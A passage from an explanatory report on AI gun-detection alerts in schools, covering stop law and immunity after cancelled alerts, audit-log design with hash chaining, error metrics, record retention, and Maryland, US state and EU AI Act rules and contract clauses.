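| *J.L.* (2000) | No, because nothing supported the tip about a gun | No |
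| *Herring* (2009) | Both sides agreed that it wasn't | Yes, because the error was isolated negligence |

An arrest that rests only on a warrant loses its basis when a court withdraws the warrant, because the warrant is the authority to arrest. But cancelling an alert doesn't automatically make every later stop unlawful, because an alert is only evidence and the officer may have other evidence. The cancellation is also evidence that there was no threat, since someone with authority examined the picture and found none.

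Suppose the officers at Kenwood had found drugs in a backpack. A prosecutor would cite *Evans* and argue that excluding the drugs wouldn't deter the police, because a principal made the mistake. The defence would answer that the resource officer and the precinct also failed to check, and that the inspector general had found weaknesses in the whole procedure rather than a single clerk's error. This argument would be even stronger if the same thing happened again.

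In a separate opinion in *Arizona v. Evans* (1995), Justice Sandra Day O'Connor agreed that the clerk's error didn't require excluding the evidence. But she thought police could still act unreasonably by trusting a poor record system, such as one that has no mechanism for staying accurate and routinely leads to false arrests. Police may use a computer record system, she wrote, but may not "rely on it blindly". An alert system that regularly fails to deliver cancellations would be open to the same criticism.

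### Qualified immunity

People can sue state and local officials in federal court for violating their constitutional rights. *Qualified immunity* protects an individual official from paying damages unless the official violated a constitutional right and earlier law had established that right so clearly that a reasonable official would have known the conduct was unlawful. The doctrine is meant to leave officials room for reasonable mistakes, but it can also keep people from recovering damages when officials violate their rights in a new way, because there may be no earlier case close enough to theirs.

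One court decision can make it easier for the next person to sue. In *Chinaryan v. City of Los Angeles* (2024), police had made a high-risk stop because they suspected a vehicle was stolen. The Ninth Circuit denied the officers immunity at that stage of the case because *Green* and an earlier case had clearly established that officers can be liable for such a stop when they have only that suspicion. The Los Angeles County Sheriff's Department's *High-Risk Stop Tactics* (2025) later warned deputies that they could be personally liable.

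These rulings only partly help people whom police stop after a gun alert. They concern suspected car thieves, and the police had no report of a weapon. They also don't bind courts in Maryland, which is in a different federal circuit. The Kenwood students can cite *J.L.*, *Whiteley* and *Hensley*, which apply nationwide, but none of those cases involved a picture that reviewers had rejected. The students' claims under Maryland's constitution may follow different immunity rules.

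Judges decide immunity separately for each officer. In a 2025 case in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, officers held a man named Jalloh, searched his car for weapons, found none and let him go. The judge granted one officer immunity but refused to dismiss the case against the other, because the parties disputed why that officer had detained and arrested him. At Kenwood, a judge could rule differently on the resource officer, a dispatcher and a patrol officer, because each knew different things.

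A city can't claim qualified immunity, but under federal law it doesn't have to pay merely because it employs the officer. The person suing must show that a city policy or custom caused the violation. In *Chinaryan*, a jury rejected the claims against Los Angeles and its police department, according to the Ninth Circuit. Someone who is stopped unlawfully may therefore recover nothing if the officer made a reasonable mistake and no city policy or custom caused the stop. Justice John Paul Stevens foresaw this in his *Evans* dissent, where he assumed that an officer who reasonably trusted a wrong computer record would be immune.

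A department that deliberately chose not to have a procedure for cancelled alerts may be easier to sue than one whose officer ignored a good procedure. Many cases end before a court decides them. A brief from NYU Law (2026) cites a $1.9 million settlement with a Colorado family whom police held at gunpoint after a number-plate alert.

### Negligence by schools and vendors

To win a negligence claim, the injured person has to prove that somebody owed them reasonable care, failed to take it, and so caused them harm. They don't have to prove a constitutional violation. In *Green*, the trial judge dismissed the negligence claim because he considered the stop lawful, but the appeals court revived it along with the constitutional claims.

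A person who sues a school district might argue that staff passed on a cancelled alert, or that the district gave staff no dependable way to see the cancellation. Many states give public schools some immunity or limit the damages they must pay, and the rules vary widely. There is also good reason to be cautious about suing a principal, because someone who thinks they see a gun shouldn't hesitate to report it for fear of a lawsuit. A claim about the district's procedures avoids this problem by putting pressure on the people who can change them.

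The Fourth Amendment restrains the government and normally doesn't apply to a private vendor, so negligence is the more natural claim against one. A false report is most likely to hurt the people on camera, so a company that sells reports about them has a weak defense if it argues that its contract is with the district and that it owed the students no duty of care.

Causation is a better defence. Omnilert could argue that the cancellation ended any danger its reviewers had created, and that the principal and the police then made their own decisions. Lawyers call such decisions a *superseding cause* if they break the link between the first mistake and the harm. The argument works well against the complaint that reviewers misread a bag of chips, but less well against a complaint about the design of the messages. If a cancellation is easy to overlook, the vendor should expect somebody to act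 on the old alert eventually.

### What the officer knew about the cancellation

Suppose a reviewer cancels an alert about a student, and an officer later stops the student at gunpoint with no other evidence of a weapon.

If the officer **knew of the cancellation**, the stop is very hard to defend, because the only evidence for it is a picture that someone with authority has judged harmless. Immunity would probably fail, since it doesn't protect officials who knowingly violate the law, and a court would have good reason to exclude anything the officer found. The stop could be easier to defend if the officer had new evidence of the kind that justifies an override.

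An officer who could have checked the alert is in Sergeant Kim's position. In February 2026, police in Sherwood, Arkansas, ordered a couple out of their car at gunpoint after a camera misread their license plate. Carscoops reports that the police noticed the error only after handcuffing both adults. Their six-week-old baby was in the back seat. The officers could have read the plate themselves, just as an officer could check the status of a gun alert if it were shown on their screen.

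The Institute for Justice also lists stops caused by withdrawn or outdated records. In Hercules, California, in 2018 and Greenville, South Carolina, in 2022, police had recovered stolen rental cars but left them on the list of wanted vehicles. Officers then detained the people who had rented or borrowed the cars, at gunpoint in the California case. The officers may have had no reason to doubt the list, but one call to the agency that had entered the car might have cleared the vehicle.

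Officers can also catch a mistake by checking the time and place. Hugo Parra spent a month in jail after San Diego police linked a friend's red Alfa Romeo to an attempted carjacking. The camera record allegedly showed the car five miles away at the time, according to Ars Technica's *Man jailed for a month despite Flock showing he was 5 miles* (2026). Parra's lawsuit is pending. A gun alert also includes a time, which an officer can use to judge whether the person in front of them is likely to be the one in the picture.

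A live status display will create new liability for officers who carelessly ignore it, which may worry some departments. But it also lets officers show that an alert was still active when they made the stop, which is far better evidence of good faith than their memory of what they heard over the radio.

A patrol officer who could not have known that the alert was wrong or cancelled will probably not have to pay damages. Whether the stop was lawful depends on what the person who sent the report knew, as in *Whiteley*. If a resource officer knew of the cancellation and told the precinct only that a student had a gun, the stop is unlawful even though the patrol officer did nothing wrong, and the resource officer may be liable for prompting it. If nobody who passed on the report knew of the cancellation, a court would have to decide whether the picture alone justified suspicion and whether the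 reviewers' knowledge counts against the department.

### The person standing next to the student

An alert that justifies stopping one student doesn't justify searching that student's friends. In the Miami case, the second officer frisked the other two young men at the bus stop, whom the caller had not accused, and found nothing. The Supreme Court did not need to rule on those searches, but it had held in 1979, in a case about customers in a tavern, that being near a suspect is not enough to justify searching someone. The Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law therefore recommends that officers identify separate grounds for each person they stop.

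Officers can't safely search one person while three others stand behind them, which may justify telling the friends to step back and keep their hands in view. Searching the friends' backpacks requires some fact about the friends, such as a bulge under a jacket or one student passing something to another. Police can reply that a gun is easy to hand to a friend, but that argument would apply to everyone at the school, since a student could have handed a gun to anybody there in nineteen minutes.

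Officers can also mistake a bystander for the suspect. The Eleventh Circuit (2025) refused immunity at an early stage of the case to officers who confronted a driver named Watkins while investigating a possible truck break-in. The call was about a different address in the same cul-de-sac. It was dark, and the officers never told her they were police. No AI was involved, but a camera alert could easily lead to the same mistake if it gives officers only a location and a few words about clothing. If a student in a grey hoodie walks away and another student dressed the same way sits in the same place, officers can recognize that they have the wrong person only by checking the picture.

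## Records that let others reconstruct an alert

An audit log is a record, made as events happen, from which people who weren't there can work out what happened. The legal questions about Kenwood depend heavily on what each person knew and when, and nobody should have to settle them from memory. For any alert, a log has to answer five questions:

1. What did the software report?
2. Who saw the report?
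3. Who decided what, and when?
4. What did the police hear?
5. What did the officers find?

The public accounts of Kenwood cover the early steps much better than the later ones. The timeline from Baltimore County Public Schools identifies the three reviewers by their jobs, but it omits when the resource officer called the precinct and what the officer said. Even the location of the chip bag is in doubt. Other accounts put it in a bin or in Taki Allen's pocket, but in a news report in the AI Incident Database's *Student handcuffed after Doritos bag mistaken for a gun* (2025), Allen says police found it on the floor. An officer could have settled this by writing one line that evening about where the bag was found.

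A log of the alert software alone would have ended with the cancellation, before the principal contacted the resource officer. The log therefore also has to include telephone calls and dispatch records.

### What to record

| Field | What it should contain |
|---|---|
| Alert identifier | One number that every system uses for this alert |
| Detection | The camera, the time of the picture, the model version, the confidence score and the threshold |
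| Evidence | The exact picture and clip each reviewer saw, including the crop and any box the software drew |
| Delivery and views | Each recipient, when the notice arrived, when they opened it, and whether the alert's status was on the screen |
| Acknowledgements | Who confirmed reading a cancellation or recall, and when |
| Decisions | The reviewer's name, role, answer and reason, and anyone they telephoned |
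| Status changes | The old and new status, who changed it, and why |
| Escalations | Every attempt to involve the police, including any that the software refused |
| Dispatch | When the report came in, its incident type, the words the officers heard, each status check, and when cars left, arrived or turned back |
| Outcome | What officers did and to whom, what they found and where, and whether the threat was real |

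The model version matters because vendors update their software. A score of 0.9 from one version may be no better evidence than 0.7 from the next, so scores from different versions can't safely be compared.

The log needs to include the exact image the reviewer saw, because the reviewer may have decided from a small crop on a phone. If investigators later watch the full video on a large monitor, any mistake the reviewer made will look more careless than it was.

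The app can record what was on the screen as well as whether someone opened a notice, since opening a notice doesn't prove that they read it. At Kenwood, a record of the screen would have shown whether zooming in had hidden the cancellation from the principal.

A draft international standard on AI logging, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), describes entries with similar parts, including a time, a source, a code for the type of event, the data itself and a severity level. It also allows people to add entries manually. Alert logs need manual entries because the alert software doesn't record telephone calls, so a resource officer who calls a precinct should add a line stating whom they called and what they said. According to the draft's introduction, developers can't fully know what is worth logging until a system is running, which is a good reason to revisit the list of fields after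 every incident. The standard had reached its final-draft stage by June 2026 but was not yet finished (Smith, 2026, *Two standards, one architecture*).

### One number and one clock

The vendor, the school and the dispatch centre keep separate records. To link them, investigators need an identifier that appears in all three.

Newer 911 systems already keep such records for calls. A guide for 911 authorities from the US National Emergency Number Association (NENA, 2020) describes a logging service in which every call and every incident has a unique identifier. The identifiers stay with a call when one dispatch centre transfers it to another, so an authority can rebuild the whole record even if parts are on different vendors' systems. The service also records automated alerts.

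However, these identifiers are assigned when a call enters the 911 network, after the vendor and the school have acted. The vendor should create the alert's number, and the school and the dispatch centre should store it beside their own. If nobody looks up the alert when someone reports it by telephone, an investigator has to link the records afterwards. The log should show who linked them, because two alerts from the same school within ten minutes are easy to confuse.

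The systems' clocks must also match. Suppose a reviewer cancels an alert at 7:06:00 and a dispatcher sends officers at 7:07:00. If the school's clock is 90 seconds fast and the dispatch centre's is 60 seconds slow, the records will show the officers leaving at 7:06:00 and the cancellation at 7:07:30. The dispatcher will appear to have sent police before the alert was cancelled, when in fact it had already been cancelled.

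Dispatch centres can solve this problem internally by running their equipment on the same time source, as New York State's *New York Codes, Rules and Regulations* require for 911 equipment, CAD systems, recorders and wall clocks. But a school's camera server, a vendor's computers and officers' body cameras are outside the dispatch centre. In a webinar on reviewing critical incidents, the US Justice Department's COPS Office warned that timelines become especially complicated when agencies don't keep their body cameras synchronised.

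A contract can require every system to set its clock from the same public time service, check the clock daily and log any error. Entries should show seconds and the time zone. In most of the United States, 1:30 a.m. happens twice on the night the clocks go back, so an entry without the time zone could refer to either one.

### Making tampering visible

After a bad incident, someone may be tempted to alter the record to make it look better. *Append-only* storage lets people add entries but not change or delete them. A reviewer who typed the wrong camera number adds a correction, and both entries remain.

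An administrator with enough access might still get around this, so the log should also use *hash chaining*. A hash function turns any piece of data into a short string of characters that works as a fingerprint, and changing a single letter of the data produces a completely different string. In a chain, each entry's fingerprint depends on the one before:

fingerprint of entry *n* = hash(contents of entry *n* + fingerprint of entry *n* − 1)

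Here is a log for an invented alert at Eastfield High School. The fingerprints are invented too, and much shorter than real ones.

| No. | Time | Source | Entry | Previous fingerprint | Own fingerprint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16:02:11 | Detection software 8.3 | Alert 5208 raised. Camera 14, north entrance. Score 0.87, threshold 0.60. Picture P1 | none | 3fa9 |
| 2 | 16:02:19 | Vendor's reviewer | Viewed P1 and a six-second clip. "Cannot tell". Forwarded to the district | 3fa9 | b07c |
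| 3 | 16:02:21 | Alert system | Notices delivered to duty reviewer and deputy; awareness-only notice to assistant principal | b07c | 91e2 |
| 4 | 16:02:40 | Duty reviewer | Opened P1, the clip and the live camera. Status: under review | 91e2 | 5d18 |
| 5 | 16:03:18 | Duty reviewer | "No". Cordless drill, battery visible below the grip; caretaker confirms by phone. Status: cancelled | 5d18 | c6f4 |
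| 6 | 16:03:43 | Deputy reviewer | Acknowledged the cancellation | c6f4 | 0ab7 |
| 7 | 16:14:02 | Assistant principal | Opened the notice. "Cancelled" on screen | 0ab7 | e83d |
| 8 | 16:14:26 | Assistant principal | Pressed "notify resource officer". **Refused: alert cancelled at 16:03:18.** Duty number shown | e83d | 7c50 |
| 9 | 16:15:05 | Duty reviewer | Took a call from the assistant principal. No new evidence; cancellation stands | 7c50 | 2b96 |
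| 10 | 16:30:00 | Duty reviewer | Outcome: harmless object, no police sent. Marked as a near miss | 2b96 | f411 |

If someone later changed the time in entry 5, its fingerprint would no longer be c6f4, but entry 6 would still contain c6f4. Anyone checking the chain would see the mismatch.

A person who controls the whole log could recalculate every fingerprint from entry 5 onwards, or delete the last few entries and leave a shorter chain that still looks correct. To guard against this, the system should regularly send its latest fingerprint to an outside body, such as the dispatch centre or a state office. The chain would then have to match a fingerprint that the school and the vendor can't alter. Even so, hash chaining can't show that an entry was true when somebody wrote it, or that somebody logged every telephone call.

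The software could refuse the request in entry 8 only because the assistant principal used the app instead of taking a screenshot and making a phone call. The refusal screen also needs a prominent instruction that anyone who has seen a gun in person should call 911.

### Four measures

A district can calculate four useful figures from its logs:

share of alerts verified = verified alerts ÷ alerts sent to an authorised reviewer

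share of verified alerts borne out = verified alerts where someone found the reported threat ÷ verified alerts with a known outcome

median time to cancel = the middle value of (time of cancellation − time of alert)

share of cancelled alerts that still reached police = cancelled alerts that someone asked police to act on after the cancellation ÷ all cancelled alerts

Suppose a district's reviewers receive 1,000 alerts in a year. They verify 12 (1.2 percent) and cancel 970, and the other 18 expire. The percentage verified doesn't measure how well the reviewers work, because lowering the software's threshold would reduce it even if they worked just as well.

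Of the 12 verified alerts, officers find a real threat in six and no threat in four, and nobody finds out whether the other two were real. The threat was therefore real in 60 percent of the ten alerts with known outcomes. The district should also publish the two unknown outcomes, as with New York's unconfirmed gunshot alerts, because the true share for all 12 could be anywhere from 50 to 67 percent.

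The median represents a typical cancellation time better than the average does. If four cancellations take 40, 50, 60 and 70 seconds and a fifth takes two hours, the median is one minute and the average is almost 25 minutes. But the median doesn't show the two-hour case, which is the dangerous one, so the district should also report its slowest cancellations. It should count expired alerts separately, because otherwise reviewers could improve their times by leaving the hard cases undecided.

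The fourth measure counts an alert as having "reached police" only if someone asks police to act on it after the cancellation. Ten people in the police department received the Kenwood alert when it first went out, so counting copies on officers' phones would include nearly every alert in such a district.

Districts can be compared only if they use the same definitions. A NENA standard defines measures for 911 calls as the time between specified events, so that different systems produce comparable figures. A state could define measures for gun alerts the same way.

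### Why near misses count

Cancelled alerts rarely reach police, so the fourth measure is very hard to estimate. If one of the 970 cancelled alerts reached them, the rate would be about 0.1 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval from about 0.003 to 0.57 percent. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from one in 38,000 to one in 175.

A year without a failure is also weak evidence that the failure rate is low. If something has not happened in *n* attempts, a common rule of thumb puts the upper limit for its true rate at 3 ÷ *n*. For 970 cancellations, that limit is about 0.3 percent, or one in 323. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below one in 10,000, the district would need 30,000 cancellations without a failure, which would take about 31 years.

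It is just as hard to tell whether a reform worked. If one cancelled alert in 1,000 reaches police, this district has a 38 percent chance of a year without a failure. If new training halves the rate, the chance rises to 62 percent. A superintendent who cites a year without a failure as proof that the training worked could easily be wrong.

*Near misses* are events that could have led to a needless police response but didn't, such as the refused request at Eastfield, a cancellation that a deputy acknowledged ten minutes late, or a recall that reached officers just before they arrived. They are much more common than failures. If the district logs 20 near misses among its 970 cancellations, the rate is 2.1 percent, with a confidence interval of roughly 1.3 to 3.2 percent. That is precise enough to detect a large improvement within a year or two.

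Near misses are useful only if they have the same causes as the real failures. A district that counted every late acknowledgement might reduce the total without making anyone safer. Staff may also report more near misses because they trust the process more, so a district should track staff reports separately from the near misses its software records automatically.

### Who may read the log, and for how long

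A log of gun alerts contains pictures of children, nearly all of them doing nothing wrong. It could also become a list of students whom software once flagged as possibly carrying a gun. The main log should therefore identify each alert by number and omit the student's name, which belongs in a separate file that few people can open. A cancelled alert should never go into a student's disciplinary record or a police intelligence file.

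People should be able to see only what they need:

- Duty reviewers and dispatchers need the live status and the pictures.
- The district's safety officials need the whole log.
- The vendor needs the technical data and its own reviewers' decisions, but no names.
- A student whom the software flagged, and the student's parents, should be able to see the entries and the picture, with other children's faces blurred.
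- An independent reviewer needs everything.

The system should also log each time someone reads the log. Otherwise an employee could browse the pictures without anyone noticing.

Omnilert declines to release the Kenwood picture, citing privacy. That is a good reason to keep such a picture from the public, but a poor one for keeping it from the student it shows.

The Maryland Center for School Safety's *Maryland Public School Critical Life-Threatening Incident After-Action Summary Report* (2026) gives 60 days as the recommended storage time for school camera images. That is reasonable for ordinary footage, but the Kenwood students sued nearly 13 months after the incident. Under a strict 60-day rule, the main evidence would have been deleted long before then.

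A district could delete the picture after 60 days if a reviewer cancelled the alert and nobody tried to act on it. If police responded, someone tried to escalate a cancelled alert, or anyone complained, the district should keep everything until the deadline for lawsuits has passed, which in many states is later for children. It can keep the written entries longer than the pictures because the entries reveal less.

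Deleting a picture doesn't have to break the chain if the log stores only the picture's fingerprint and the picture is kept elsewhere. The fingerprint can also show that a surviving file is exactly what the reviewer saw. It can't do this for a screenshot, because a screenshot is a different file with a different fingerprint, even if it looks identical.

Outsiders now depend mostly on news reports and official statements. Each year a district should publish the four measures with the counts behind them, the number of near misses, and what it changed as a result. The public doesn't need names or pictures. The district should give totals for all its schools combined, because classmates could easily identify the student behind a small school's only alert.

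### Review after an incident

Maryland already has a procedure for reviewing what state rules call a critical life-threatening incident. One such incident, in Montgomery County's schools on 15 April 2026, involved references to past mass-casualty attacks. The school system notified the Maryland Center for School Safety the same day, met with police and a center representative on 27 May, and submitted its report the next day. The center published a summary on 26 June.

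This is quick, and it produced some practical lessons, including that poor lighting and badly placed cameras had made the first footage useless for identifying the culprit. But the school system led the review of its own incident, and the published summary contains no timeline of the response, so readers can't check whether the officials' conclusions were right. A review of a false gun alert should include the timeline, and somebody other than the school, the police or the vendor should lead it.

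Maryland's inspector general for education is a good model for part of this. The governor, the attorney general and the state treasurer must all agree on the appointment, which makes the office less dependent on any one of them. It can subpoena witnesses, take testimony under oath and compel people to hand over records, according to the Maryland Office of the Inspector General for Education's *Annual Report 2025* (2025). It can also examine companies that do business with school systems, so a vendor can't withhold its part of the log just because it is a private company.

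The office has only 16 positions for the whole state and received 583 complaints in the year to November 2025. Its *Response to Department of Legislative Services Budget Analysis* (2026) explains that school systems hand over documents in stages, so an investigation can take years. One county's school board refused to cooperate. The office finished its Kenwood investigation within six weeks but could not confirm the district's account of its staff training because nobody supplied attendance logs.

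The office oversees education, but half of what happened at Kenwood took place inside a police department, so a police oversight body would have to examine the dispatch records and the officers' conduct. The two reviewers should work from a single timeline. Contracts and local agreements could require the vendor, the school and the police to give both reviewers a complete copy of their logs within 24 hours of any armed response to an alert, so that the reviewers don't have to wait for documents. They could then compare the fingerprints with the outside copies before anyone had much time to change anything.

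The district should have to respond publicly to the findings by a fixed date. The Baltimore Banner reports that Baltimore County had until 9 January 2026 to respond in writing to the Kenwood report. A deadline helps only if missing it has consequences. In another case, the inspector general's office asked Prince George's County schools to reply by 21 November 2025 and was still waiting in late January.

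### Will staff be afraid to cancel?

The main objection to detailed logs is that they expose reviewers to blame. Reviewers already have strong reasons to avoid rejecting alerts, and a log adds another because it will identify anyone who cancels an alert about a gun that turns out to be real. Reviewers may therefore stop cancelling doubtful alerts, which would cause the needless police responses the log was meant to prevent.

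This concern is serious, especially in a district that investigates only missed guns. The district should examine needless armed responses just as closely, so that forwarding a picture is no longer the safe choice for the reviewer. It should also promise not to punish honest mistakes by people who followed the procedure, and reserve discipline for those who falsify the log or knowingly bypass a cancellation.

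A log can also protect staff. The three people who cancelled the Kenwood alert have a record showing that they made the right decision within two minutes. Even a reviewer who turns out to be wrong is better off with the exact image and a written reason than with a lawyer's account of what they should have seen.

But a district can't promise that outsiders won't use the log to assign blame. A court can order it to hand over the log, and the parents of a child who has been shot will want to know who cancelled the alert. Some employees may respond by settling difficult cases by phone, which leaves no record.

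Reviewers are probably protecting themselves if, after detailed logging begins, they cancel a smaller share of alerts and answer "cannot tell" more often, even though the pictures are no harder to judge than before. In that case, the district could have two people make each difficult decision together, so that neither has to answer for it alone.

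## Which laws, standards and contracts require these safeguards

Most of the safeguards described so far bind a school or police department only if it adopts them or signs an agreement that includes them. The constitutional limits on stops are binding, but courts apply them only after a stop. Maryland has passed two laws since 2025 that affect AI in schools, but neither has a rule for cancelled alerts. The EU's AI Act has detailed rules on human oversight, but they don't apply until December 2027 and may not cover most gun-detecting cameras.

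### Maryland's weapons-detection study

In May 2025, five months before the Kenwood incident, Maryland's governor approved a law requiring the Maryland Center for School Safety to study the best ways to find weapons in the state's middle and high schools and report them quickly to police. The study must cover AI software and how well it works with existing cameras.

The law has no provision on withdrawing a report. If speed were the only test, a system that sent every alert straight to the police would do well. The Center must also request any available assessments of each technology's efficacy, bias and risk management, and it could consider cancellations as part of risk management. The Center's final report was due on 1 December 2026. The law imposes no duties on schools or police, and it expires at the end of June 2027.

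It also keeps what the Center learns about individual school systems out of the public record. There is a good reason for this, since an attacker could use a list of schools without cameras. But parents then can't use the study to find out how many alerts their own district cancelled, or how many of those reached the police anyway.

### Maryland's school AI law

Maryland's Artificial Intelligence Ready Schools Act took effect on 1 June 2026. It gives school systems 120 days from the publication of state guidance to adopt an AI policy, which meant a September deadline for most, according to Conduit Street's *Deadline for AI Policies in Local Schools Approaches in Maryland* (2026). The article describes these as policies on AI in classrooms. The Senate's version of the bill, the Maryland General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Ready Schools Act* (2026), also requires each school system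 to name an AI coordinator and use a state rubric when choosing AI tools, but it doesn't mention weapons, alerts or the police.

One provision of the bill could still affect gun detection. Since July 2025, Maryland's state agencies have been allowed to buy or deploy a new AI system only if it complies with the state's AI policies. The Maryland Department of Legislative Services' *Fiscal and Policy Note* (2026) explains that this restriction did not apply to public schools and that the bill would hold their AI purchases to the same standards. Maryland defines AI broadly enough to include software that finds guns in video.

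Baltimore County's contract with Omnilert runs until May 2027, according to Conduit Street's *Safer Schools* (2023), so its renewal or replacement may be the first test of the provision. The district could then require every notice to show a live status. But purchasing rules only control what a district buys, and the Kenwood alert reached the police outside the product, through a principal and a resource officer.

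### State laws on other kinds of alert

Legislators elsewhere have already written verification rules for other alerts. Under Virginia's 2025 law on number-plate readers, a notification from the system is not, by itself, reasonable suspicion. Before stopping a car, an officer must either develop independent grounds or confirm that the plate or vehicle matches the record. This rule addresses misreadings, so it would have required Sergeant Kim to look at Denise Green's plate in San Francisco. It would not have helped someone driving a rental car that police had recovered but left on the stolen list, because the plate would have matched the outdated record.

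Since October 2024, Maryland law has barred police from relying on a facial recognition match alone to establish probable cause. A similar law on gun alerts could require a person to confirm the weapon and the dispatcher to check the alert's status before officers confront anyone.

Florida's burglar alarm law requires a monitoring company to telephone the premises before asking for police and, if nobody answers, to try another way of verifying the alarm. The calls aren't required if the alarm has working cameras or microphones that let the company's staff verify the signal. The law wouldn't have applied to the clarinet incident, which happened in Florida, because a gun alert from a school in session isn't a burglar alarm. The incident still shows the weakness of the exemption, because ZeroEyes's reviewer had a picture, but a call to the school might have revealed the dress-up day.

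Other school-safety laws are mainly meant to speed up the police response. New Jersey adopted Alyssa's Law in 2019, and several states have since adopted versions of it. The law, named after a student killed in the 2018 Parkland shooting, promotes silent panic alarms linked to the police. That direct link makes sense when a frightened teacher presses a button, but it would be a mistake to copy it for software alerts that nobody has reviewed.

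States can also attach conditions to funding. Kansas opened a $10 million grant programme in January 2026 to install ZeroEyes in schools, according to the Kansas City Defender's *Eight Police Cars Swarm a Black Teen, Guns Drawn*. A state that pays for the software could easily require each district to show that it has a reviewer on duty and a written agreement with its police.

A federal executive order of December 2025 may discourage some states from acting, because it directs agencies to penalise states whose AI laws conflict with federal policy. But an executive order can't repeal a state law. The order also calls for a proposal to Congress that would override state AI laws, except those on child safety and on states' own purchase and use of AI. Rules for gun detection in public schools would have a good claim to both exceptions.

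### Does the EU's AI Act cover gun-detecting cameras?

The EU's AI Act places its strictest duties on *high-risk* systems, a category that depends mainly on what the vendor intends the system to do. The category includes software that evaluates or classifies emergency calls from people, and software that dispatches police, fire or medical services or sets their priority. A program that listens to calls to 112, Europe's emergency number, and flags some as life-threatening is high-risk even if a call-taker makes the final decision.

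Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), software that warns of an emergency belongs in the AI Act's category for emergency calls and dispatch only if its specific purpose is to decide when or where to send responders. A camera doesn't receive calls from people, so the part on emergency calls doesn't apply to it. The draft also places weapon detection, gunshot detection and number-plate readers outside the law-enforcement category. The Act's education category doesn't cover them either, since it concerns admissions, assessment and cheating in tests.

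Detecting a gun on camera is therefore not a high-risk use in itself, but deciding to send police because of it may be. The draft suggests these answers:

- If a camera alerts a school's reviewer, who decides whether to call the police, the software is probably not high-risk.
- If the software alerts the dispatch centre and recommends sending an armed unit, it probably is.
- If one program detects guns and another ranks those alerts for dispatch, the European Commission would assess them together, so the vendor can't avoid the rules by splitting the product in two.

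A ZeroEyes-style service, in which a human reviewer presses "dispatch", is harder to classify. Adding a reviewer doesn't take a system out of the high-risk category, so its classification depends on its intended purpose. A vendor could describe its alerts as information only while knowing that police treat them as a reason to respond. The same problem arose with the awareness-only notice at Kenwood, where the label didn't determine how the recipient responded. Regulators should examine both the manual and how customers connect the product to the police.

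The guidelines are a draft, and even a final version would not bind the EU's courts.

### What the high-risk rules require

For systems that do count as high-risk, the European Commission's *Article 14* requires human oversight. The vendor must design the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, reject or reverse its output, and stop it safely.

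Baltimore County's reviewers could already do the most important of these things, as they showed by cancelling the Kenwood alert. Article 14 does not explicitly require that such a reversal reach everyone who received the original output. It can reasonably be read as requiring this indirectly, because oversight must also reduce the risks of "reasonably foreseeable misuse", and a vendor that texts pictures of apparent guns to principals can foresee that one will forward a picture. But a vendor could answer that its duty ends when the reviewer presses "cancel", so an explicit rule would be better.

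Article 26 of the European Union's AI Act also requires organisations that use high-risk systems to keep the automatic logs they control for at least six months. The period must also suit the system's purpose, and six months would have been too short for the Kenwood lawsuit. Only the AI system generates these logs, so they could omit telephone calls.

The Act's strictest check applies to *remote biometric identification*, such as live facial recognition in a station. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people with the necessary authority have separately verified it. According to a recital in the European Union's *AI Act Documents*, one of them may be the system's operator, and it can be enough for the system to log both checks automatically. Two officers who look at the same blurred face and press "yes" could therefore satisfy the rule, although the second check may add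 very little.

The two-person check also doesn't apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum if EU or national law considers it disproportionate. This exception removes the check where a mistake may do the most harm, because a wrong match can lead police to draw their guns. Governments can argue that a small police unit may not have a second trained person available when a dangerous suspect walks past. A better exception would let officers follow the person while a colleague checks the match remotely.

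### Dates after the 2026 postponement

The high-risk rules were due to apply in August 2026. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amendment in force since July, moved the date to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as emergency dispatch and biometric identification. For AI in products that other EU safety laws regulate, the date is 2 August 2028.

Systems already in use before the relevant date come under the rules only if their design later changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change. A dispatch centre that installs high-risk software in 2026 and leaves its design alone could therefore run it for almost four years before having to comply.

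Vendors and the organisations that use their AI must already take measures to support their staff's understanding of it, whether or not the system is high-risk. These measures must take into account the people on whom the AI is used. A European school with gun-detecting cameras should therefore already be teaching its staff what an alert means, though the amended text does not require it to guarantee that any employee reaches a particular standard.

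*How the AI Act Will Shape the Future of Emergency Services*, from the European Emergency Number Association (EENA), advises emergency services to review their practices so that they comply with the Act. EENA's members would be wise to start with the connections between alert software and dispatch software, since these may determine whether a system is high-risk.

### Voluntary standards and school–police agreements

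In the United States, the closest thing to a national rule is ATN-01, the alarm industry's voluntary standard. Under it, an operator who learns that an alarm was false must call the dispatch centre and cancel the response. The standard binds a monitoring company only if a contract, a licence or a local law requires the company to follow it. APCO, the dispatch officials' association, has a data standard that can carry an alarm's updates, but that standard doesn't require a dispatcher to read them before sending a car.

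Schools and police usually set out the role of resource officers in a *memorandum of understanding*. The National Association of School Resource Officers recommends one for every programme, and the US Justice Department requires one when its hiring grants pay for the officers. The memorandum typically covers the officers' duties, their chain of command and how information is shared. As one of the few documents that both the school system and the police sign, it is the obvious place for a rule on alerts.

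A useful clause might read:

> "An officer who learns of an AI alert from school staff will check its status with the duty reviewer before requesting a police response, unless someone reports seeing a weapon or hearing shots. The precinct and the dispatch centre will make the same check before sending officers to confront anyone. If they cannot reach the reviewer, officers may wait nearby."

The clause should include the duty telephone number and specify who is responsible for a breach. A promise of "close cooperation" alone would have changed nothing at Kenwood, because the principal, the resource officer and the precinct did cooperate quickly, but on a cancelled alert.

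Students normally can't sue to enforce these agreements, because they are promises between two public bodies, and a new police chief may lose interest in them. A county council could make the clause more durable by passing it as a local law.

### Vendor contracts

A vendor contract can require things that no police agreement can, because the vendor controls the software. At minimum, it should oblige the vendor to:

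- show an alert's current status above every picture, including in links it has already sent
- deliver a cancellation to every original recipient within a fixed number of seconds, and report who has not opened it
- test its reviewers with staged guns and harmless objects, and disclose both error rates
- hand over complete logs after an armed response
- let the district leave without penalty if the system repeatedly misses these targets

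The district should run its own trial before paying for the full system. It could raise twenty alerts with a toy pistol, cancel each one, and ask a principal who doesn't know about the test to open the notices late. If the principal misses even one cancellation, the district needs to change the display.

The contract can't bind the police unless they sign it too. It also can't stop a principal from taking a screenshot, so the school system needs its own staff rule. A vendor may reasonably refuse to pay for the consequences of that screenshot, but it should accept responsibility for a notice that hides the fact that the alert was cancelled.

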